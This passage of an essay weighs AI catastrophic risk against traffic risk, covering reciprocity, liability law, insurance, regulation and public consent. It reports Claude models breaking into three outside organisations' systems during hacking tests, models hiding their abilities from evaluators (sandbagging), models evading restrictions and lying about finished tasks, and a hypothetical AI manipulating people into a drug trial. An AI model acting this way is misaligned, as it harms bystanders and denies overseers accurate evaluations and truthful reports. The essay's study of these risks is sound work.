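Counting connections only partly solves the problem, because it shows how far a fault might spread but not how much harm it would do. A program that sends birthday reminders to ten million people has more connections than one that controls a dam, but a fault in the dam program could do more harm. Whether the risks are comparable also depends on who the victim is. Two firms whose trading algorithms react to each other may impose equal risks on each other, but they may also endanger a retired teacher who owns a few shares and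 poses no risk to either firm.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, applies the test to much larger harms. If an AI system did cause a catastrophic loss, Trout writes, it would certainly have created a "disproportionate, excessive risk of harm, relative to the victim's risk-creating activity". (The phrase is Fletcher's, by way of Lior.)

Trout infers the size of the risk too quickly from the size of the loss. Häggström mentions the wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 that led to the First World War, but hardly anyone would say that a driver who took a wrong turn there had imposed an excessive risk of world war on Europe. Trout's conclusion is plausible nonetheless, because Fletcher's test compares the risks that people impose on each other. An ordinary person has almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, so even a small risk of one from a developer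 would be out of proportion to anything she imposes in return. Whether developers should therefore face strict liability is a separate question, and Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence.

Suppose that releasing a certain model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. This figure is illustrative, and Häggström thinks the current risk is far higher. The release is then exactly as dangerous to Jones, who lives beside the route of McCarthy's Sunday driver, as the drive is. But the driver endangers only the few people he passes, while the company endangers about eight billion, so the expected number of deaths from the release is 8,000. The average British driver in the earlier estimate imposes a total risk of 15 in a million a year, so about 530 million such drivers would impose as much risk in a year as this one release.

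Häggström is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms, and perhaps nobody should put much weight on the 8,000 figure. But the lack of reciprocity doesn't depend on it. Jones can expose the driver to a similar risk by driving past the driver's house, but he can't expose AI developers to a risk like the one they impose on him, because he has no AI model to release.

### Three organisations outside the test

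AI developers already impose nonreciprocal risks on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed its tests of their hacking skills. It reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three outside organisations.

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find hidden data. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left an internet connection open, although the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. According to TechSpot, one model extracted login details and got into a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's live data.

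The incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs Anthropic had reviewed, or about one in 23,500, and the harm was limited. In frequency and severity, they were more like minor road accidents than catastrophes. But the three organisations were like people under a flight path. They had no part in the tests, and nothing suggests that they posed a comparable danger to Anthropic. They may benefit a little if testing makes later models safer, but they would have benefited just as much from tests with the internet disconnected.

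### Developers would die too

A defender of AI developers could point out that they and their families would die in a catastrophe along with everyone else. This makes them unlike the managers of the robotaxi company.

An example from Häggström helps test this reply. A taxi reaches a bridge that has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks his three passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

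The driver would face the same danger as the passengers, but the risk is not reciprocal, because they impose no danger on him. In the notation used for the town, the chance that he kills any given passenger is r_ij = 1/100, while the chance that that passenger kills him is r_ji = 0. His own risk from the jump isn't counted in either number, because reciprocity compares the risks that two different people impose on each other.

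Sharing a risk is easy to confuse with imposing risks on each other when people do both. Suppose every resident of a town owns a car that could set off a disaster that kills everyone. Each resident shares the danger from her own car and imposes the same danger on all the others. If only one resident owned such a car, he would still die in the disaster, but nobody would be endangering him in return.

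Shared danger does give the taxi driver a reason to be careful. It is also some evidence that he thinks the jump is worthwhile, though perhaps only for him. Suppose a friend has promised him a million pounds if he clears the gap. He might think the gamble worth taking, but his passengers would still gain only five minutes. For a passenger with forty years left, a 1 per cent chance of death shortens expected life by nearly five months.

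The head of an AI company may also have more to gain than the people he endangers, and the fear of death has not stopped the industry. Häggström cites a 2023 interview in which Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Both companies went on building more capable models. Their leaders may believe that the benefits justify the danger, or that someone else would build the models anyway, but these beliefs need their own defence. Unlike the taxi driver, the companies have also not asked the people they endanger whether they accept the risk.

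### Does using AI endanger other people?

More than a billion people use AI, and they arguably share responsibility for its risks, because they pay for subscriptions and their demand encourages companies to build the next model. Residents of the town who give up their cars still endanger one another by calling robotaxis, so AI users may endanger one another in the same way.

Someone who uses an AI agent to interact with other people's computers creates some risk for them, and they may do the same to that person. If two people use similar agents for similar work, the risks between them could be as reciprocal as those between two drivers.

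The argument that customers help create the risk is less convincing for catastrophe. A robotaxi endangers a pedestrian because somebody called it, whereas a company may create a dangerous model before it has any customers. Häggström notes that developers have to run a model internally to test it, which may itself be dangerous if the model is good at manipulating people. No customer had asked for the Claude runs that broke into the three organisations' systems, either.

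Users do contribute money, but each contributes very little. If we held a billion users equally responsible for half of the one-in-a-million risk, each would impose on any other person a 5 in 10 million billion chance of death. Users would impose equal risks on each other, but the company would still be responsible for the other half of the risk, and no single user imposes a comparable risk on it. A woman who dislikes the risk would also barely reduce her own danger by cancelling her subscription.

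Some users are far more dangerous than average. Someone who used a model to help build a biological weapon would impose a grave risk on everyone, including the developers. But that would not make the risks reciprocal between the developers and a student who uses the same model to check her essays, just as a drunk driver doesn't make a cyclist any more dangerous to others.

Most of the world's eight billion people are not among the first billion users of AI, so any balance of risks among users excludes them. Widespread use still makes AI somewhat more like traffic, mainly because many of the people exposed to its risks also benefit from it.

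### Companies and countries that race each other

The risks are closest to reciprocal among the developers. Suppose five companies each impose a one-in-a-million chance of death on everyone in the world every year. Any two of the companies' heads then impose the same risk on each other. A bakery worker bears a yearly risk of five in a million from the companies and imposes nothing comparable on any of their heads.

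The risks that the five developers impose are reciprocal only if we leave everyone else out of the community of risk. The same is true of the two men who race each other through the streets, and a pedestrian has, if anything, more reason to complain about two racers than about one.

The same problem arises between countries. American and Chinese developers may endanger each other's citizens about equally, but a farmer in Kenya bears the risk from both, and her country has no frontier AI company. Even in the United States, most people, like her, play no part in training frontier models.

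A race between AI companies can also increase the total risk. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), racing is one of the main reasons frontier AI companies invest too little in safety. Häggström compares their behaviour to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both would do better if they cooperated.

A company has a better argument if it can show that a more reckless rival would take its place, because the public would then be safer with the company than without it. But this argument relies on reduced danger rather than reciprocity, and it can't be true of every company at once. Häggström recounts how distrust of DeepMind helped lead to the founding of OpenAI, and how distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic and xAI. Each group of founders may have believed it would be more responsible than the last, but each also added a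 competitor.

The danger that competing AI developers pose to one another does not make AI more like ordinary traffic for everyone else. It may explain why a company finds it hard to stop while its competitors continue, just as a driver may find it hard to buy a small car when others keep buying larger SUVs.

### Could everyone benefit?

If AI benefits the people it endangers, the lack of reciprocity may not matter much. Many people already use it for work, study or advice. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) that about one person in six worldwide used generative AI in the second half of 2025. Among people of working age, the share was 24.7 per cent in the global North and 14.1 per cent in the global South.

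Use is an imperfect measure of benefit. A patient who has never used a chatbot may benefit from a drug that AI helped discover, while a translator may use AI every day and earn less because of it. Still, judging by the figures, the present benefits seem to be spread much more unevenly than the risk of catastrophe, which falls on everyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that future benefits could be large enough to justify a very high risk to people now alive. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, because everyone alive today will die anyway without a great medical advance.

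In a simple version of the argument, a person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence could keep her risk of death as low as a healthy young adult's, she might expect to live about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it increases her expected lifespan when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when p is below about 97 per cent.

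This applies the net advantage condition to an enormous benefit, and it requires no reciprocity. But the answer depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If AI added only ten years to each survivor's life, a man of eighty with eight years left would gain on average at any risk below about 56 per cent, while a girl of five with seventy-five years left would gain only at a risk below about 12 per cent. At a risk of 30 per cent, the man should want the gamble and the girl should refuse it, but both would have to accept the same decision.

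The simple version also compares building superintelligence now with never building it. If waiting makes it safer, waiting may be better even for people who want to live for 1,400 years. Roughly 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year. With a risk of 20 per cent today, a year's delay would be worth it on average if it brought the risk below about 19.4 per cent. Bostrom's fuller models allow for delay, and on many assumptions the best course is to move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pause briefly before full deployment.

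These calculations leave out people not yet born, because Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. Häggström cites a much earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, more than a million times as many as are alive now. A reader can think that some of these possible people should count without giving each of them full weight.

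Even for people now alive, the argument shows only that they *could* benefit. The net advantage condition requires that they have good prospects, and Hansson's fifth rule also requires that they get a fair share. A longevity treatment that only the rich could afford would leave everyone else in the position of the walkers when the hundred richest residents drove for pleasure. But if developers and governments could credibly offer the benefits to everyone, this would narrow the gap between AI development and traffic more than any of the other replies would. A woman who expects her children to escape a fatal disease has a reason to accept some danger, even if she endangers no one in return.

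### Can other risks make up the difference?

Everyone imposes some risks on other people. An AI developer might argue that since he accepts the risk from Jones's driving, Jones should accept the risk from his AI.

Fletcher allows this kind of exchange for background risks, since one neighbour's cat can offset another's dog. But the risks have to be similar in size. If a company with 5,000 staff released the model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected deaths would be 8,000, or 1.6 per member of staff. That is more than 100,000 times the risk that an average British driver imposes in a year. Hurd's doubts about how to classify risks are less of a problem here than with ocelots and hanging safes, because the difference is so large that the answer would be the same under almost any classification.

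Even Jones has some chance of causing a global catastrophe. Häggström suggests that anyone who crosses a street has a chance of more than 1 in 10^30 of setting off a chain of events that ends in one. No one knows the true figure, but even if it were a billion billion times higher than that, it would be only a millionth of the risk from the model.

Hansson's fourth rule lets people exchange different kinds of risk without matching their sizes, as long as each person gains from the whole system. *Gain-of-Function Research* applies his approach to experiments that can make germs more dangerous. The people who live near such a laboratory don't keep dangerous germs of their own, so they can't be exchanging the same kind of risk with it. They might still gain from any resulting vaccines. But then the vaccines would justify the experiments, whether or not the neighbours also imposed risks by driving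 cars or keeping dogs.

Different kinds of risk can offset each other more easily when both are small. If a shop's AI agent sometimes overloads a neighbour's website, and the neighbour's delivery van sometimes scrapes the shop's wall, the two owners may reasonably decide to accept both risks.

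## Can AI risk be limited, compensated and authorised as traffic risk is?

People accept some dangers from others that they can't impose in return. A town lets lorries through because a crash rarely kills more than a few people, the police record it, and an insurer pays for much of the damage. Residents can take a quieter street, drivers have to follow rules, and voters can demand a lower speed limit. If AI development met the same conditions, the public might reasonably accept its dangers too, even without endangering developers in return.

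### The same number of expected deaths

Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, out of a world population of about 8.2 billion. A yearly chance of human extinction of about 0.015 per cent, or 1 in 6,800 (1.2 million / 8.2 billion), would cause the same number of deaths on average.

By the method used for the town of drivers, either risk would take just over eight minutes of expected life a day from an individual with forty years left. For a woman who gained half an hour a day from AI, the benefit would be much larger than the loss. The extinction risk would also be fairer in one respect, because it would fall on everyone equally, whereas crashes kill far more people in poor countries than in rich ones.

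But the deaths would be distributed very differently. At today's rate, traffic kills about 120 million people in a century, while everyone else carries on. A 0.015 per cent yearly chance of extinction means about a 1.5 per cent chance that everybody dies within a century; otherwise nobody would die from this cause. As Hansson argued about nuclear war, an average is little help with a risk like this because no other decisions could balance out the loss.

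The calculation also covers only people now alive. Traffic crashes hardly affect whether humanity survives, but extinction would prevent all future generations. An AI catastrophe might instead leave most people alive but permanently without control over their future, and a count of deaths would miss that harm.

### Estimates without crash records

Estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count as the police count crashes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* (2026). Spread evenly over ten years, 10 per cent is just over 1 per cent a year, about seventy times the rate that would match traffic. Hubinger thinks the risk from current models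 is low, but worries about systems that help to build ever more capable successors. Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 per cent in 2023, and Häggström also puts the risk well into double digits.

Others think such numbers are speculation. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) recall a Buddhist tale in which a hare, hit on the head by a falling fruit, believes the earth is ending and starts a stampede. They give no probability of their own. They object that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, especially to disadvantaged groups, and that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate.

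That is a reasonable worry, though it isn't obvious whether the conflict of interest would lead Hubinger to overstate or understate the risk. A warning can advertise a product's power. But he spoke while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when its bankers probably didn't want talk of human extinction.

The two sides agree that data is lacking. Jecker and colleagues quote Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI, who wrote that this risk, unlike that of asteroid strikes, has no actuarial statistics. Ten years without a disaster would not settle the argument, just as residents of the town where a car trip could set off a disaster would learn very little from a safe century.

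Häggström compares AI developers with the physicists who built the first atomic bomb. Some of the physicists wondered whether the test explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They thought it very unlikely and went ahead in July 1945, but a 1946 report on the question still called further work "highly desirable". When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the accompanying report concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but added that more research was needed.

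Companies test their models for dangerous abilities, but Häggström argues that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a clever enough model may hide its abilities during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI updated its testing framework in 2025, it listed sandbagging among the abilities it did not yet test for. A bad driver can also behave well for the examiner, but he will probably have a few minor crashes before he kills anyone, and even his worst crash could not kill everyone.

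If the sceptics are right and the chance of catastrophe is negligible, much of the contrast with traffic disappears. The remaining harms would be things like a wrong diagnosis, a fraud or a break-in to a company's database. Courts can deal with these, and insurers can count them once enough have occurred. AI companies would then be in much the same position as a firm with a fleet of lorries. They would still impose risks on people who impose none in return, and those people could ask for a fair share of the benefits, which is close to what Jecker and colleagues want.

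Even then, AI accidents might not be as independent of one another as car crashes are. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that many businesses depend on a few model providers, so a single fault could cause losses at all of these businesses at once.

A "negligible" risk also has to be very small. A 1 per cent chance of extinction over the next hundred years implies about two thirds as many expected deaths as traffic, even though someone who gave that estimate would sound sceptical compared with Hubinger.

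### Two per cent at a time

No activity is perfectly safe, so perhaps people should decide how much risk of extinction they would tolerate. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this limit a person's Faust parameter and gave his own as 2 per cent. Häggström explains that Aaronson would not halt AI development if the risk were lower, because other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might save us from them.

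This is a limit for AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against using it for each new model, because if 2 per cent is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next one, and for every rival's model too. If each release independently carries a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.02, it passes one half at the thirty-fifth release:

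- After 34 releases, 1 − 0.98^34 ≈ 49.7 per cent.
- After 35 releases, 1 − 0.98^35 ≈ 50.7 per cent.

Several companies releasing a few models a year could get there within a decade.

The releases may not be independent. Suppose all of the 2 per cent comes from doubt about a single question, such as whether a certain training method makes models turn on their developers. If the first release goes well, the other 34 probably will too, and the total risk could stay close to 2 per cent. If each release carries a 2 per cent risk, the total should lie between that figure and the total for independent releases. But later models will be more capable, so their risks could be higher.

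To keep the total risk from 35 independent releases at 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about 0.058 per cent, or 1 in 1,700. The limit then works like Fried's risk pool, except that nobody allocates it. A company that took a 1 per cent risk on one model would use up about half of what Aaronson would allow for all AI development.

Risk from car trips accumulates in the same way, but the trips also cause deaths at a fairly steady rate, so a town can see that it has allowed too much traffic and respond. With extinction risk, the first sign that the total was too high could be the catastrophe itself.

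### Strict liability or negligence?

If a harm leaves someone to sue, a court could make the developer pay. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil begins with how courts judge driving. If a man runs someone over in his SUV, the court asks whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to others.

Weil expects courts to treat AI in the same way under negligence law. They would ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, not whether it should have built a model that nobody fully understood. Because the usual precautions may not be good enough, Weil would make frontier AI developers pay for harm however careful they were, as the law does for people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger.

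In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, published a model bill along these lines. Under the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, developing, training and releasing a frontier model would count as an abnormally dangerous activity. This would avoid the common-usage test, which exempts driving from strict liability and might one day exempt AI. The developer would be strictly liable for harm that reached any of these thresholds:

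- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury or illness in at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion of damage to property
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Deaths and injuries could come from one event or add up over twelve months. The bill would not make users or businesses that build products on someone else's model liable, and developers could not pass the cost on to them by contract. Compared with traffic law, this places the burden sensibly, since a shop that uses a chatbot has little chance of finding a dangerous flaw in it.

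Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that negligence is the better general rule. His main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, while much of the benefit goes to other people. In one of his examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a digital wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might make the model a worse teacher for everyone. Similarly, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a medicine might make its model refuse to answer worried parents.

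Weil would use prizes and subsidies to reward some unpaid benefits, such as safety research that helps every developer. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help with the medicine question, because the developer would keep the money whether or not its model answered. The subsidy would have to reward particular answers in particular situations, and it is hard to imagine a government office doing that well.

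This is a good argument against strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, which ordinary uses such as programming lessons rarely cause. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous abilities overlap with useful ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker shut down a power grid, or help the grid's engineers fix the flaws first.

Ramakrishnan also argues that negligence can cover the choice to do something at all, as well as the precautions taken. Social norms allow a truck driver to take the scenic route to the grocery store, even though the extra miles endanger pedestrians. Ramakrishnan sees no similar norm in favour of releasing a dangerous model. A court could find the release itself negligent. In a 1951 English case, the judge Lord Reid said that if people could not play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial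 risk, they should not play there at all.

### When the developer cannot pay

Liability has less effect on a developer when the damage would exceed what it could pay. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion in one case and $5 trillion in the other. The release that could do more damage is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it owns, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, it has some reason to do so, because it might escape liability by showing that it took reasonable care.

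This assumes that a jury would be fair to a developer after a trillion-dollar disaster, which may be optimistic. If the jury found that the developer had been careful, the victims would get nothing, like the cyclist whom Blair hit when his tyre burst. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that he is concerned mostly with preventing harm and preserving benefits, and less with justice between the two parties. But someone who wants compensation to repair an unequal exchange does care about that justice, and would find it hardest to accept leaving the careful developer's victims uncompensated.

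The two rules differ less when a model plainly misbehaves, for example by stealing money on its own initiative. Ramakrishnan would then let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone.

Weil agrees that a bankrupt company has no reason to care how much worse a disaster gets, and that nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil therefore proposes making companies pay for near misses while they still have money. If a model did limited harm in a way that could easily have led to a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial cannot find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Another system with the same fault might wait until it could cause much greater harm.

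Punitive damages for near misses work only if near misses are common. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion for one incident. If there are 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion. With only ten near misses, the limit is $100 billion, and if the company's first accident kills everyone, it never pays anything.

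A court would also have to decide how much to award for a near miss. Claude's intrusions into three organisations' systems did little damage, but they could be signs of a larger danger. To set punitive damages for the intrusions, the court would need an estimate of the catastrophe that might have happened instead, and Hubinger and the sceptics disagree about such estimates.

Trout proposes a different approach, based on the liability rules for nuclear power. For incidents that cause catastrophic losses, or easily could have, the developer alone would be liable, even if it had been careful. The law would cap this liability and require the developer to insure against it. American nuclear plants have operated under a liability cap since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

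Insurance is the most promising part of the traffic model for AI. Trout suggests that the companies that get furthest ahead in AI may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay for the risk now, whatever they believed about it. In the nuclear industry, insurers pool their money and send specialised engineers to inspect plants, so they partly act as regulators.

The cap is harder to defend. Trout doubts that a limit much above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, but that sum is only about $24 for each person on earth. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the aim is to compensate victims, because it weakens the incentive to avoid the worst disasters. Regulators also know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI systems much more powerful than today's. Trout intends the scheme only for insurable catastrophes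 and would leave anything worse to the government.

*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) takes a middle position, in which different kinds of AI harm fall under different rules. That seems sensible, because the same technology can give bad legal advice and help someone break into a power station.

### What insurers will cover

For now, much of the insurance industry is moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced standard clauses that let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. One of the clauses removes cover for bodily injury and property damage arising from generative AI. Carrier Management (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen more and more insurers apply to state regulators to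 use the clauses.

Some insurance is available. *Gallagher Re* describes policies that cover a model's poor performance or fabricated output, and separate ones that cover harm to third parties. The Royal Gazette names Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo among the companies that sell such products. These policies may suit a firm whose chatbot gives customers the wrong price.

The sums available to AI developers look small compared with the harms in the model bill. By October 2025, OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks, according to Semafor, although reports disagreed about the figure. That is less than a third of the property damage that would count as catastrophic under the bill. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers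 can cover. Anthropic's insurance had not paid all of a $1.5 billion settlement in a copyright dispute that involved no physical injury.

Someone hit by a car in Britain can usually count on an insurer to pay what the driver owes them. The Future of Life Institute's bill would give victims of AI a stronger legal claim than many pedestrians have, but it does not require insurance. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the institute's short case for the bill, warns of failures too large for any insurer to cover. If losses could be that large, the developer probably couldn't cover them either.

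Car insurance also had to develop over time, and LawAI credits insurers with helping to make driving safer over the twentieth century. Because they paid for crashes, they encouraged safety training and, later, devices that record how people drive. Crashes were common enough for them to see whether such measures worked. EconoFact notes that AI insurers lack reliable data on losses. GovAI thinks that policies paying out billions are possible by 2030, but only if the whole industry works together. That might be enough for a large cyberattack, though no policy could compensate anyone for extinction.

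### Licences, standards and inspectors

In most countries, people must pass a test before driving alone. Governments also set safety standards for new cars, even where manufacturers do their own testing, as in the United States. AI developers also do much of their own testing, but they have largely written the standards themselves.

Laws in California and New York now make frontier developers adopt and disclose safety protocols and report serious incidents. Ramakrishnan notes that California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that commits what would be murder or theft if a person did it. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), regulators in the European Union presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties. But the EU abandoned a separate proposal on AI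 liability in early 2025, and neither American state requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a model.

Voluntary standards can matter in court as well. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI company that skipped a cheap and well-known safety test could not defend itself by saying that its rivals skipped it too.

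The deeper difficulty is that nobody knows what a good test for frontier AI would be, whereas a driving examiner knows what safe driving looks like. Weil argued in 2024 that no rules a regulator could write would make frontier AI safe, short of a worldwide ban on models above some level of capability. Regulators have learned more since then, but no accepted test yet shows that a highly capable model is safe.

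Outside inspectors can still find problems that a company would rather not discuss. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked developers about their models' behaviour. Ramakrishnan reports that the companies described models that got round restrictions and lied about having finished a task. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and that it could request narrow redactions to their reports but could not veto them. This is better than relying on a company's word. However, Anthropic chose to let METR in, whereas drivers have to take a test, and an examiner can keep a bad driver off the road.

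Ramakrishnan thinks that liability alone may even discourage companies from looking for dangers, since what they find could help someone sue them. He therefore wants a government body or neutral experts with the power to check that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. Traffic law does something similar when it requires regular car inspections, so that an owner can't avoid responsibility for worn brakes by never looking at them.

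Speed limits also work because a town can change them later. A company that runs a model on its own computers can likewise withdraw it or add restrictions. But once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it can't get back the copies other people have.

### Opting out

People can avoid some AI risks, for example by not asking a chatbot about their symptoms. But the three organisations that Claude broke into had no such choice, and no one can protect themselves from extinction by not using AI or by moving to the countryside.

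Jecker and colleagues mention a standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability. A parent who keeps a child away from a busy road reduces the child's exposure. Individuals can't reduce their exposure to a catastrophe that kills everyone, so they depend on developers and governments to reduce the hazard or prepare for a crisis.

People who can't avoid a risk might still consent to it. Häggström finds that the kind of consent a patient gives before surgery doesn't carry over to projects that affect everyone. Requiring it would again let any one person veto a project. If a majority could decide for the rest, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call this informed consent, because those people had no right to opt out.

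Drivers don't have everyone's individual consent either, so the lack of it can't be a special objection to AI. Häggström instead asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw no sign of such elections. Collective consent would not satisfy everyone, but it corresponds to authorisation on the roads, where a pedestrian who loses a vote on speed limits has at least had a say.

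Opinion polls are weaker evidence. Häggström cites a 2023 American poll and a 2025 British one as signs that a silent majority wants to slow the race towards superintelligence. The polls count against any claim that the public has already accepted the risk, but agreeing with a pollster requires no commitment. Cincinnati's proposed law to limit the speed of cars got far fewer votes than its petition had signatures.

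Americans did vote on part of the AI industry on 3 November 2026. According to a CNBC count reported by Political Wire, ten states had 41 local measures on data centres, and voters sided against the data centres on nearly all the measures. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The votes were about what to build in particular places, and someone who voted against a data centre may have no objection to AI. They show that people can refuse a local burden, but a town that keeps out a data centre faces the same chance of catastrophe as before, since a company can train its model somewhere else.

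A US vote on AI risk would be closer to what Häggström wants, but Americans are only about 4 per cent of the people an American company's model could kill. A farmer in Kenya, for example, would have no vote. Häggström proposes regulation in the United States first and binding international agreements soon afterwards. Those agreements would give the Kenyan government a say, though not the farmer directly.
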